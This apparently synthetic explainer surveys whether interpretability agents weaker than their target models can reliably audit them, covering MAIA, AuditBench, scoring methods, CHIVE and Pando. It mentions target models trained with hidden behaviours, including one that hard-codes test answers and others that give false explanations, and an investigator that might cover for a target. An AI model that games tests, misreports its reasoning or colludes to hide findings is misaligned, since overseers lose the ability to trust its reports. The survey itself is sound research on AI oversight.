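# Weaker interpretability agents investigating stronger target models

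## What is a weaker interpretability agent, and why would anyone build one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. For most of its history, people did this by hand. A researcher guessed what some part of a network did, designed an experiment to check the guess, and usually had to revise it. An interpretability agent is an AI system that does the same job. It proposes hypotheses about another model, called the target model, runs experiments on it, and revises the hypotheses based on the results. In most experiments so far, the agent has been more capable than the target model, often by a wide margin. A weaker interpretability agent is one that its builders deliberately keep less capable than the target model, hoping that they can trust it more. It is an open question whether such an agent can still reach accurate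 conclusions.

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of calculations. The intermediate results are numbers called activations, and each neuron, a single unit of the network, produces one of them. Some neurons respond to something a person can easily name, but many respond to a mix of unrelated things, so researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the activations (in effect, a weighted combination of many neurons) that responds to a recognisable property of the input.

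Researchers can study a model through its outputs or its internals, and the two can give different answers. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, imagines a doctor who tells an AI system that a patient has a cough and shortness of breath and recently took a long flight. The system suggests a lung infection. The doctor can ask why, but the explanation is just more output, and the model may have made it up after the fact. Someone who could read the activations might find the features for lung infection strongly active and those for air travel completely inactive, which would suggest that the model had ignored the flight.

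Methods that use only a model's outputs are called "black-box", and those that use its internals are called "white-box". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours, and divides an investigating agent's tools into these two groups. The black-box tools change how the agent prompts the target or samples from it. One of them, prefilling, forces the target to begin its reply with words the agent chooses. The white-box tools read or alter the target's activations.

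### One investigation, from question to description

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, is still the clearest example of the whole loop, although it is old for this field. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built it at MIT on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, and used it to study image-recognition networks (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024).

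An investigation starts with a question in plain English, such as what a particular neuron detects. GPT-4V receives the question and the documentation for a small library of Python functions. Some of these functions feed images to the target and return the neuron's activation, along with a mask that highlights the part of the image responsible for it. Others search the ImageNet photograph collection for the 15 images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a text description, or edit images on instruction. MAIA writes a short program that combines the functions it chooses, receives the results, and then writes the next program.

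MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* follows one neuron through this process. MAIA began with the photograph search, which returned people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. The neuron might have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties, and the photographs could not settle which because these features tend to appear together in them. So MAIA made images that varied these features separately. When it edited a bow tie onto a picture of a face, the neuron's activation rose. The edit left the face in place, so the rise is evidence that the neuron responds to neckwear.

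After a result like that, MAIA revises its list of hypotheses and runs further experiments on those that remain. Rott Shaham and colleagues show it trying a bow tie on a pet as well as on a child. The prompt instructs MAIA to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, and only then to write a specific final description ("dogs running on the grass", not just "dog") and a short label.

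MAIA did not always follow these instructions. In one run it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more strongly than any of the photographs had, then stopped and based its answer on that one image. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias. To limit it, they let MAIA pass images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the earlier experiments and so can describe the images without favouring a hypothesis. Despite such lapses, on 100 neurons from each of three vision models, MAIA's descriptions predicted responses to new images better than those of an earlier system that labels a neuron in a single pass, and often about as well as those of human experts using the same tools. But the investigator was stronger than its targets, since GPT-4V could write code and plan experiments while the networks it studied could only process images.

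Agents of 2026 keep the loop but can also intervene on the target's internals, whereas MAIA could change only its inputs. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a tool for activation patching, which records what a single component computes when the target runs on one sentence, inserts that into a run on a different sentence, and measures how the output changes. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses per round and made about 14 tool calls for each component. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, present an agent called HYVE that writes its own code for such interventions, states beforehand which result would refute its hypothesis, and carries refuted hypotheses into the next round as ruled out. Agents have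 also begun to look for features to explain, rather than only explaining those they are given. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* adds a second loop, in which an agent searches the activations of Google's Gemma-2 models for such features.

The extra freedom has not reliably produced better answers. In the tests by Haklay and colleagues, the agent did about as well as the same Claude model did when it received a fixed batch of experimental results and described the component in one go. The investigators in these studies, too, were much stronger than their targets. Haklay and colleagues used targets ranging from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B, while HYVE's were mostly small transformers built to carry out a known algorithm.

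### What "weaker" means

An agent is weaker than its target model if it is below the target on a stated measure, and the capability gap is the size of the difference. The measure has to be stated because an agent can be below its target on one measure of capability but not on another. These measures include parameter count, general capability, knowledge of the subject matter and skill at experiments.

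Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a network, is the easiest measure of a model's strength to write down and probably the least informative. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) presents a model with 3 billion parameters that matches or beats several open models of 30 to 560 billion on reasoning benchmarks. Many commercial models have no public parameter count.

General capability, meaning performance across a broad range of benchmarks, is closer to what most people have in mind, but judging it by a model's reputation can mislead. In AuditBench, the investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, which is more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, the fairly large open model from which the main targets derive. Haiku 4.5 is also newer by most of a year, but it can look like the weaker model because it comes from the small and cheap end of Anthropic's range.

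Knowledge depends on model size much more closely than reasoning does. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall across 16 models, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters, rose with the logarithm of size. Each tenfold increase in parameters improved recall by roughly the same amount, and size accounted for about four fifths of the variation between models. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that larger models improve more dependably in knowledge than in reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter model fits this pattern, since it trails the big general models on knowledge-heavy tests. An agent built on it to study a 70-billion-parameter model might therefore be smaller and know less than its target, yet match or beat it at mathematical reasoning. How much the missing knowledge would matter depends on the question. An agent that knows no organic chemistry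 will struggle to name a feature that responds to one class of compounds, however well it designs its experiments, unless it can look the chemistry up.

Skill at experiments is another separate ability, and it includes both planning tests and carrying them out. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models as the agent. Human raters scored the plans for testing a hypothesis from 0 to 2, on a small sample of 17 components. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, averaging 1.71 against 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code finished without an error, the lowest rate of the four, compared with 93% for Sonnet. Despite its weaker plans, Sonnet also correctly described what the target did more often, in 75% of cases against 63% for GPT-5.4.

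An agent can also score well by recalling published results rather than by experimenting well. One of the mechanisms Haklay and colleagues gave their agent was the well-known set of components that GPT-2 Small uses to work out who receives the drink in a sentence about Mary and John. When they asked Claude Opus 4.1 about this mechanism without any experiments, it listed the components and their published roles from memory. Its answers in the real investigation depended partly on evidence, because they got much worse once shuffled data made up more than about 70% of the results it saw. Still, a weaker agent that remembers less of the literature could score lower on such a test even if it is just as good at experiments.

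### Alone, with tools, or trained for one job

Much also depends on what counts as the investigator. A weak agent working alone has only its own abilities and a way to talk to the target. AuditBench includes such an agent, with only ordinary chat access. It could submit ten guesses per run about the target's hidden behaviour, and at least one was right in 35.5% of runs.

The same agent did better with a more powerful tool. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a tool in which a second language model writes many varied openings for the target to continue, and the success rate rose to 58.0%. The tool made the whole system more capable without changing the agent. Similarly, MAIA's descriptions improved when its builders swapped in a better image generator, which led them to suspect that the tools limited the agent more than its skill in using them. Better tools can therefore help weak agents, but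 if a tool contains a strong language model, somebody has to trust that model, which is what the builders of a weak agent wanted to avoid. A tool like activation patching adds power without adding another model to trust.

A small model trained only for interpretation learns to turn activations directly into words. It doesn't propose hypotheses or run experiments, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. The best-known models that work this way are activation oracles, which *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces as language models trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. These oracles are usually as large as their targets, though. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle and the target are in practice the same chat model with different adapters, which are light sets of extra weights. An agent can also have access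 to an oracle. Sheshadri and colleagues included an activation oracle among their agent's tools, and a weak agent that consults an oracle of the usual kind is relying on a model as large as the target.

### Why accept the handicap

The reason for building a weaker agent is safety. An investigator whose reports help decide whether a company releases a model could do damage if its own aims are bad, by leaving out findings or covering for a target that shares its aims. A less capable agent may do less harm because it would have more trouble constructing a deception that survives checking. The newest and strongest model also most needs investigating when people have had the least time to test it, whereas an older or smaller model may already have earned some trust. A weaker agent's findings don't necessarily deserve more trust, though, since an honest mistake can mislead people as badly as a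 lie.

### Two abilities

Such an agent has to be able to come up with the right hypothesis about the target and to tell a right hypothesis from a wrong one. It could have one of these abilities without the other.

Researchers disagree about whether it is harder to find the right hypothesis or to test it. Sheshadri and colleagues think it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to find the right one among many possibilities. One of their targets cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A white-box tool showed the agent features related to competitive programming, a very direct clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Khan and colleagues report nearly the opposite. The stronger models in their study almost always formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but later wrote incomplete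 test plans and broken code.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. HYVE's agent receives one component of a small network, which can do only a limited number of things, and has to write working code to test an idea about it. The agent in AuditBench faces an almost unlimited range of possible behaviours, but can often check the right idea with a few well-chosen messages. Khan and colleagues also scored whether a hypothesis followed from the observations, which is an easier standard to meet than whether it was true. The investigators in both studies were more capable than their targets, so neither result shows which of the two abilities would fail first in an agent less capable than the model it studied.

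## How can an agent's hypothesis about a model be tested?

A weak agent can test a hypothesis about a stronger model by experiment, because the target model produces the result, and the same experiment gives much the same result whichever agent runs it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explains a short animation script. The script contains a function, randomNum, whose two inputs are named "max" and "min". Gemma's explanation states that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it really returns values from 2 to 11. One hypothesis is that the names cause the error, since "max" is not actually the maximum. The investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and ran Gemma 30 times. The error appeared in 1 reply, compared with 26 out of 30 under the original names.

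The agent would still have had to think of the edit and read the replies correctly. Counting the errors requires knowing what the function returns, which Gemma itself usually got wrong. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable than Gemma, so it was unlikely to fail at either step. An agent less capable than its target could fail at both. Tests differ in how much of this work they leave to the agent. Some also use another model as a judge, which must be capable enough too.

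### Simulation scoring and ablation scoring

The best-known test asks whether a description of a neuron is good enough to predict the neuron's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced it at OpenAI. It needs two language models besides the target. The explainer sees passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The simulator sees only this description and some text, and guesses the activation on every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations:

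$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the simulator's guess, and a bar marks an average over the sample's tokens. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and a score near 0 means they are useless. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator to study GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters.

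Correlation doesn't show whether the description captures what matters for the target's output. Ablation scoring gets closer to this by overwriting the neuron's activations with the simulator's guesses and measuring how much the output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, write the score as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x))]}$$

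In this formula, $m(x)$ is the target's normal next-token predictions throughout a text $x$. With $n=s(x)$, the simulator's guesses replace the neuron's activations, and with $n=\mu$, the neuron's average activation replaces them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. AvgJSD is its average over the positions in the text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over texts. If the guesses disturb the output a quarter as much as the average activation does, the score is 0.75. If they disturb it just as much, the score is 0, and the description was no more useful than knowing the average. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

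Both scores need a simulator that can apply the description, and a weak agent may not have one. If a correct description names a class of organic compounds that the simulator can't recognise, the description gets a low score, and the score doesn't show that the simulator caused it.

Easier tasks help to some extent. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried two. In detection, a model reads whole passages and picks out the ones that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that should activate the feature. EleutherAI found that smaller models could give reliable scores on these tasks. Scoring a million features cost about $125 with GPT-4o mini, compared with $4,700 for simulation. The size of the scoring model still affected the scores, even for identical descriptions, although scores from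 large and small models tended to rise and fall together. Most of this work used Llama 3 70B to study GPT-2 and Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the scoring model was again stronger than the target.

### How an over-broad description can score well

EleutherAI also describes a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose an explainer misses this condition and writes "the word 'stop'". The following numbers are for the sentence "Don't stop at the bus stop", assuming that each word is one token and that the feature has an activation of 10 whenever it is active.

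| Token | Real activation | Guess from "the word 'stop'" |
|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 10 | 10 |
| at | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 1.67 and 3.33. The numerator is 66.7 and the denominator is 105.4, so the score is 0.63. The description is wrong half the time it predicts an activation. Yet 0.63 is high for this work, where the average score for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL was 0.147.

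This sentence also tests the description more severely than most would, because it contains a counterexample. Bills and colleagues often scored neurons on a mixture of the passages that activated them most and some random ones. With ten passages of six tokens each, five containing "don't stop" and five random, the over-broad description would score a perfect 1 if "stop" appeared in none of the random passages. It would still score 0.90 if one of them mentioned a bus stop.

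*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) calculates how likely such a sample is to expose the mistake. If a fraction $p$ of all passages contain a counterexample, the chance that five random passages include at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^5$, or about $5p$ when $p$ is small. If one passage in a thousand contains a counterexample, the sample would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time.

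The problem comes more from the choice of passages than from the use of correlation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They made correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checked whether each score fell. Correlation passed this test, but failed when they computed it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs.

A better way to catch an over-broad description is to write new text that fits it and run the target on that text. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), such tests penalise descriptions that are too broad, whereas slightly broad ones pass detection and fuzzing. A weak agent can do this without a judge, since it can check the target's activations on each text. But it has to write varied sentences, because an agent that wrote only "don't stop" and "won't stop" would not discover that its description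 was too broad.

A description can also be accurate and still fail to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of 101 features that shared the label "plural nouns". It proposes asking a judge to distinguish text that activates one feature from text that activates its closest neighbours. This requires a finer distinction than detection does, and is probably harder for a weak judge.

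Other safeguards need hardly any ability. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) compares a description's score with the score of a simple rule that uses only, say, token positions, and with the score of a description shuffled in from elsewhere. A weak agent could run both comparisons. It should also keep its scoring procedure fixed, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices about this procedure account for most of the variation in the scores.

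### Confident descriptions that turned out to be wrong

In its summary of the paper, OpenAI reported that most of the descriptions scored poorly, but that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one scoring at least 0.8. In 2023, simulation scoring therefore seemed to have identified at least a small set of well-explained neurons. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions more directly.

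They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything it covers and nothing else. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence, and then ran GPT-2 XL on the sentences. To look for omissions, they searched a large body of text for phrases that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the phrases that fitted its description (the precision), and the description covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron (the recall). One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, activated on a sentence with "Wednesday" in it but not on one with "Thursday". Descriptions with higher simulation scores were no more accurate, but all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that a relationship would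 be hard to detect.

Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons encode the year, copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They made swaps like this on several tasks, choosing neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions of them had scored. On most tasks the chosen neurons had about as much effect as random ones, but a group of neurons for numbers did somewhat better than chance.

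Single neurons may be the wrong thing to describe, and Huang and colleagues partly agree, since they found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. But the choice of neurons also mattered, because the effect was much larger when they chose neurons whose activations were high on the relevant words and low on others. A simple calculation found these better neurons without any language model, although it had the advantage of using the test's own sentences.

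The result and the models are old, and the investigator was much stronger than the target. The result is still encouraging for weak agents in one respect, because GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences that exposed mistakes by GPT-4, a more capable model. It could do so because GPT-2 XL's activations on those sentences determined whether GPT-4 was right. Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. But this doesn't show whether a weak model could write good test sentences for a feature that it doesn't understand.

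Vague descriptions are harder to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". A description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" can't be tested until someone decides whether it includes pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a formal language, such as a programming language. For descriptions about spelling, they used a short program to decide which words were covered, and a weak agent could run such a program as reliably as a strong one.

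### Swapping components that supposedly do the same job

Another test compares an agent's conclusions with those of human experts, but it can't show whether a correct answer came from investigation, memory or a good guess. Haklay and colleagues had GPT-5 compare their agent's descriptions with those in published studies of the same mechanisms, and the agent did fairly well. But Claude Opus 4.1 already knew the mechanism from the Mary and John example, and GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing it. For a different mechanism, which keeps track of what is in which box, Claude guessed something close to the published account without running an experiment.

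The published account may itself be doubtful. One study had described a component of the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues ran 150 ordinary passages through the model, the component attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Weaker agents would mostly have to study newly trained models, which have no published account.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer. Their agent sorts a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, into groups that supposedly do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. For each pair of heads, they exchange the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average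 change in the model's next-token predictions:

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The silhouette score, a standard statistic, then compares each head's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

Across five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings were better than random on every task and usually worse than the experts', although its best run beat the experts on three tasks. On four tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the experts'. The agent was far more capable than all of its targets.

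A weak agent could run this test without help, because it only requires exchanging weights and measuring outputs. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of heads, since a mechanism with 64 heads has 2,016 pairs to compare. More seriously, the test checks only how the heads are grouped, so an agent that grouped them correctly but described them completely wrongly would get the same score.

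### Predicting what a change would do

The randomNum example comes from CHIVE, a system Karvonen and colleagues built to explain odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. CHIVE samples 30 replies to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 flags anything unexpected. Opus then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each. Karvonen and colleagues turn the results into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between.

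One way to test an explanation of why a model did something is to check whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim about what the target would do if the prompt were changed, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. They then let it consult tools that read the target's activations, including activation oracles and feature descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions. With Gemma-3-27B as the target, Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of them.

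The outputs of one tool, which describes activations in words, suggest why. They often mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Karvonen and colleagues had barred the predictor from running the edits, since that would have revealed the answer. An agent doing real work could run them, so the result matters more for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so.

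Karvonen and colleagues write that their labels are valid regardless of the investigator's capability, because the labels come from rerunning the target. But the labels also depend on another model reading the target's replies correctly. In CHIVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers a fixed yes-or-no question about each reply, such as whether it gives the wrong range for the function. This is much easier than investigating, and a weak model could do it for many behaviours. However, a weak model couldn't reliably judge whether an advanced proof contains a mistake, and a target stronger than the agent will produce more replies that are this hard to check. A weak agent might also miss such mistakes while investigating, and so overlook the behaviours most worth explaining.

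The value of an explanation also depends on which model reads it. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to five other models ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. One of the two was Qwen3.5-397B, which is much larger than Gemma-3-12B, so the study includes a rare case of a weaker model trying to predict a stronger one. The explanations helped the weakest readers predict the behaviour better, but because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, they misled the strongest readers. A weak agent could therefore correctly find that an explanation improves its own predictions, even though a more capable reader would predict better without it.

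Karvonen and colleagues also think that telling good hypotheses from bad ones matters more than coming up with them, at least when the task is to explain one known behaviour. They took four cases in which an interpretability tool had supposedly suggested the cause, and asked two older Opus models to guess it from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But these were strong models, and a weak agent might not guess as well.

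### What would questioning alone have revealed?

An agent that succeeds with an interpretability tool might have done just as well by asking the target to explain itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to separate the tool's contribution from that of the target's explanations. It uses 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, trained to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, under one rule a request might violate policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input has ten fields, but a rule uses only one to four of them. When asked for their reasons, a third of the models give the true rule and a third give a false rule that uses none of the same fields. The remaining third were not trained to explain themselves.

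The agent sees ten inputs with the target model's decisions and sometimes one extra source of information. GPT-5.1 works out a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 uses the rule to predict the target's decisions on 90 other inputs. Both are far more capable than the target. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
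|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The target's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance of each field, from the target's internals | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| None, with a simple program in place of the language models | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the target worked better than any tool when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, the best tool was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each input field contributed to the decision. Tools based on features or circuit tracing also read the target's internals but gave no reliable benefit. They mostly reflected which fields were in the input rather than which ones the target used to decide.

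Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the agent has seen, $V$ the target's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the target's decision on it. The best achievable accuracy with the tool exceeds the best achievable accuracy without it by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much information the tool adds about the decision beyond everything else the agent has. If the tool adds none, the limit is zero. But this limit applies to an ideal predictor that makes full use of its evidence, which a weak agent doesn't. A tool could help a weak agent just by presenting the same information in an easier form. Testing whether the tool gives access to the target's internals would therefore require comparing the weak agent using the tool with both the same agent and the best available predictor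 working without it.

The scoring needs no judge, since a prediction either matches the target's decision or doesn't. A weak agent could run this part without help on any model that gives yes-or-no answers. Only the target's developers could train it to explain itself truthfully or falsely, and in practice they would train small stand-in models instead.

The last row of the table is the most encouraging result here for weak agents. The program generates 200,000 possible decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten decisions, and lets the rest vote. It cannot process language, yet it beat GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 working from the same ten decisions. When the target's explanations were false, it nearly matched those models using the best tool. It only had to eliminate candidates because Zhong and colleagues had specified the form of the rule and the fields the rule could use. Nobody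 can provide such a specification for an ordinary language model, so a weak agent would first have to come up with a set of hypotheses that included the right one.

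## Does understanding a stronger model take a stronger investigator?

A weak agent would be more likely to come up with the right hypothesis if stronger models had more parts than weaker ones but the parts were no harder to understand. People disagreed about this as soon as OpenAI published its neuron descriptions in May 2023. GPT-4 had described the neurons of a much weaker model, and some readers concluded that the investigator always has to be the larger model.

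Others replied that an investigator needs only a fixed level of ability. Above that level, in their view, a larger target takes more work because it has more neurons, but no single neuron gets harder to describe. Their opponents thought that a smarter mind uses more sophisticated algorithms, and that analysing them takes proportionally more intelligence. They compared a weaker investigator to someone less used to debate, who may follow each claim separately but not how the claims depend on each other. Both positions rested mostly on intuition.

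### The argument for a fixed threshold

The case for a fixed threshold has three premises:

1. The model splits into parts.
2. Each part is simple for an investigator who already understands the parts below it, meaning those that supply its inputs.
3. An investigator who understands all the parts understands the whole model.

If these hold for models of every size, then an agent that can understand one simple part can understand any model, given enough time.

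A toy network shows the argument's appeal. Suppose each neuron performs one elementary operation, such as "and" or "or", on two neurons in the layer below. A neuron in layer 6 can then depend on up to $2^6 = 64$ of the network's inputs, and a neuron in layer 32 on up to $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. Nobody could describe the layer-32 neuron directly in terms of those inputs. But an investigator who has worked through the first 31 layers has only one more operation to understand. The same method might help the struggling debater. Someone who can't follow "if A then B" can first get used to "not A" as a single idea and then learn "either not A or B", which is logically equivalent.

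In a real network, it is hard to find parts that satisfy all three premises at once. Neurons clearly satisfy the first. They trivially satisfy the second, because a typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. But someone who knows this about every neuron knows only what is in the file of weights, and still can't explain why the model refused a request. Features and other parts with recognisable roles would reveal much more about the whole model, but the model may not split neatly into such parts, and some of them may not be simple.

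### Does a model have simple parts?

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few features at a time. The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that a model running on them performs much worse, as if it had been trained with far less computing power, and that the damage grows when researchers replace activations at several layers. So even a perfect description of every feature would leave out something the model uses. This may be a fault of the current method rather than of the models, and it affects strong investigators as much as weak ones.

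Researchers also look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that together carry out some task. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), this search usually assumes that each of the smallest components performs only one operation. If a component performs two, an agent could describe it correctly for one task and wrongly for another.

Chess provides some evidence on whether the parts of a stronger system are simple. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, is far stronger than any human player and learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately read many human chess concepts from its activations. This supports the fixed threshold, because weaker human players had already named some of what AlphaZero computes.

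The later *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It examined a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers could still be simple, because they may combine several familiar concepts to choose a move and no longer represent each one separately. But human concepts were least useful in the layers that Lomasov and colleagues credit with the model's stronger play. OpenAI likewise suggested that its method worked poorly on larger models because later layers might be harder to explain.

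The toy network avoids this difficulty because each of its neurons has only two inputs. A neuron in a large language model can have thousands, and an investigator has to find a short description of what those inputs do together, which usually takes a suitable concept. A chess player who knows what a fork is can describe one piece attacking two others in a single word, while a beginner has to list the squares. How simple a part is depends partly on which concepts the investigator already has, so a part that is simple for a strong agent might not be simple for a weak one.

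### From the parts to the whole

An agent may understand every part separately without knowing how the parts interact. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples among $n$ parts, and both numbers grow much faster than $n$.

| Parts | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

An agent running one experiment per second could test every pair among 1,000 parts in less than six days, but testing every triple would take more than five years. Sometimes an effect appears only when three parts are changed together. For example, under the Pando rule about oversight, logging and estimated risk, an agent that started from a request with high oversight, logging on and low risk would see the decision change only after altering all three.

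Most parts of a model probably don't interact this strongly, and an agent with enough computing power can run many experiments. To that extent, the growing number of combinations increases the computing power an investigation needs without requiring a more capable agent. But an agent that can't test every combination has to guess which ones matter, and a more capable agent would probably guess better.

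Mistakes about individual parts also add up. Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of 20 steps, and the agent understands each step correctly with probability $p$. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right with probability $p^{20}$, which is 36% when $p$ is 95% and 82% when $p$ is 99%. To get the whole chain right 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. Two agents could therefore score almost equally on single components but differ greatly in how often they explain a long computation correctly.

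Errors may not be independent, though. If one misunderstanding causes several of them, the agent will get the whole chain right more often than 36% of the time, but it will make more mistakes when it fails. The agent can also check its work, because it can read the target's activations at every step. It could predict the activations halfway through the chain and compare them with the real ones, then do the same within the half that contains the error. If exactly one of the 20 steps was wrong and the error carried through to later steps, five comparisons would be enough to find it. An agent that caught and corrected four in five of its mistakes would raise its accuracy per step from 95% to 99%. Checking could therefore make up for much of an agent's weakness, provided that it can recognise a mistake and knows how to fix it.

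Many investigations don't require understanding the whole model. An investigator checking whether a model is deceiving its users might only have to understand a tiny fraction of the network. The third premise then matters less, but the investigator still has to find the right fraction and make sure that nothing outside it contributes to the deception.

### Concepts the agent lacks

Perhaps the most serious objection to a fixed threshold is that the target may use a concept the agent doesn't have. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses this problem for human investigators. Some concepts that a model can understand and people can't may become understandable with effort or a good explanation. The rest are "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, people may never be able to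 explain it.

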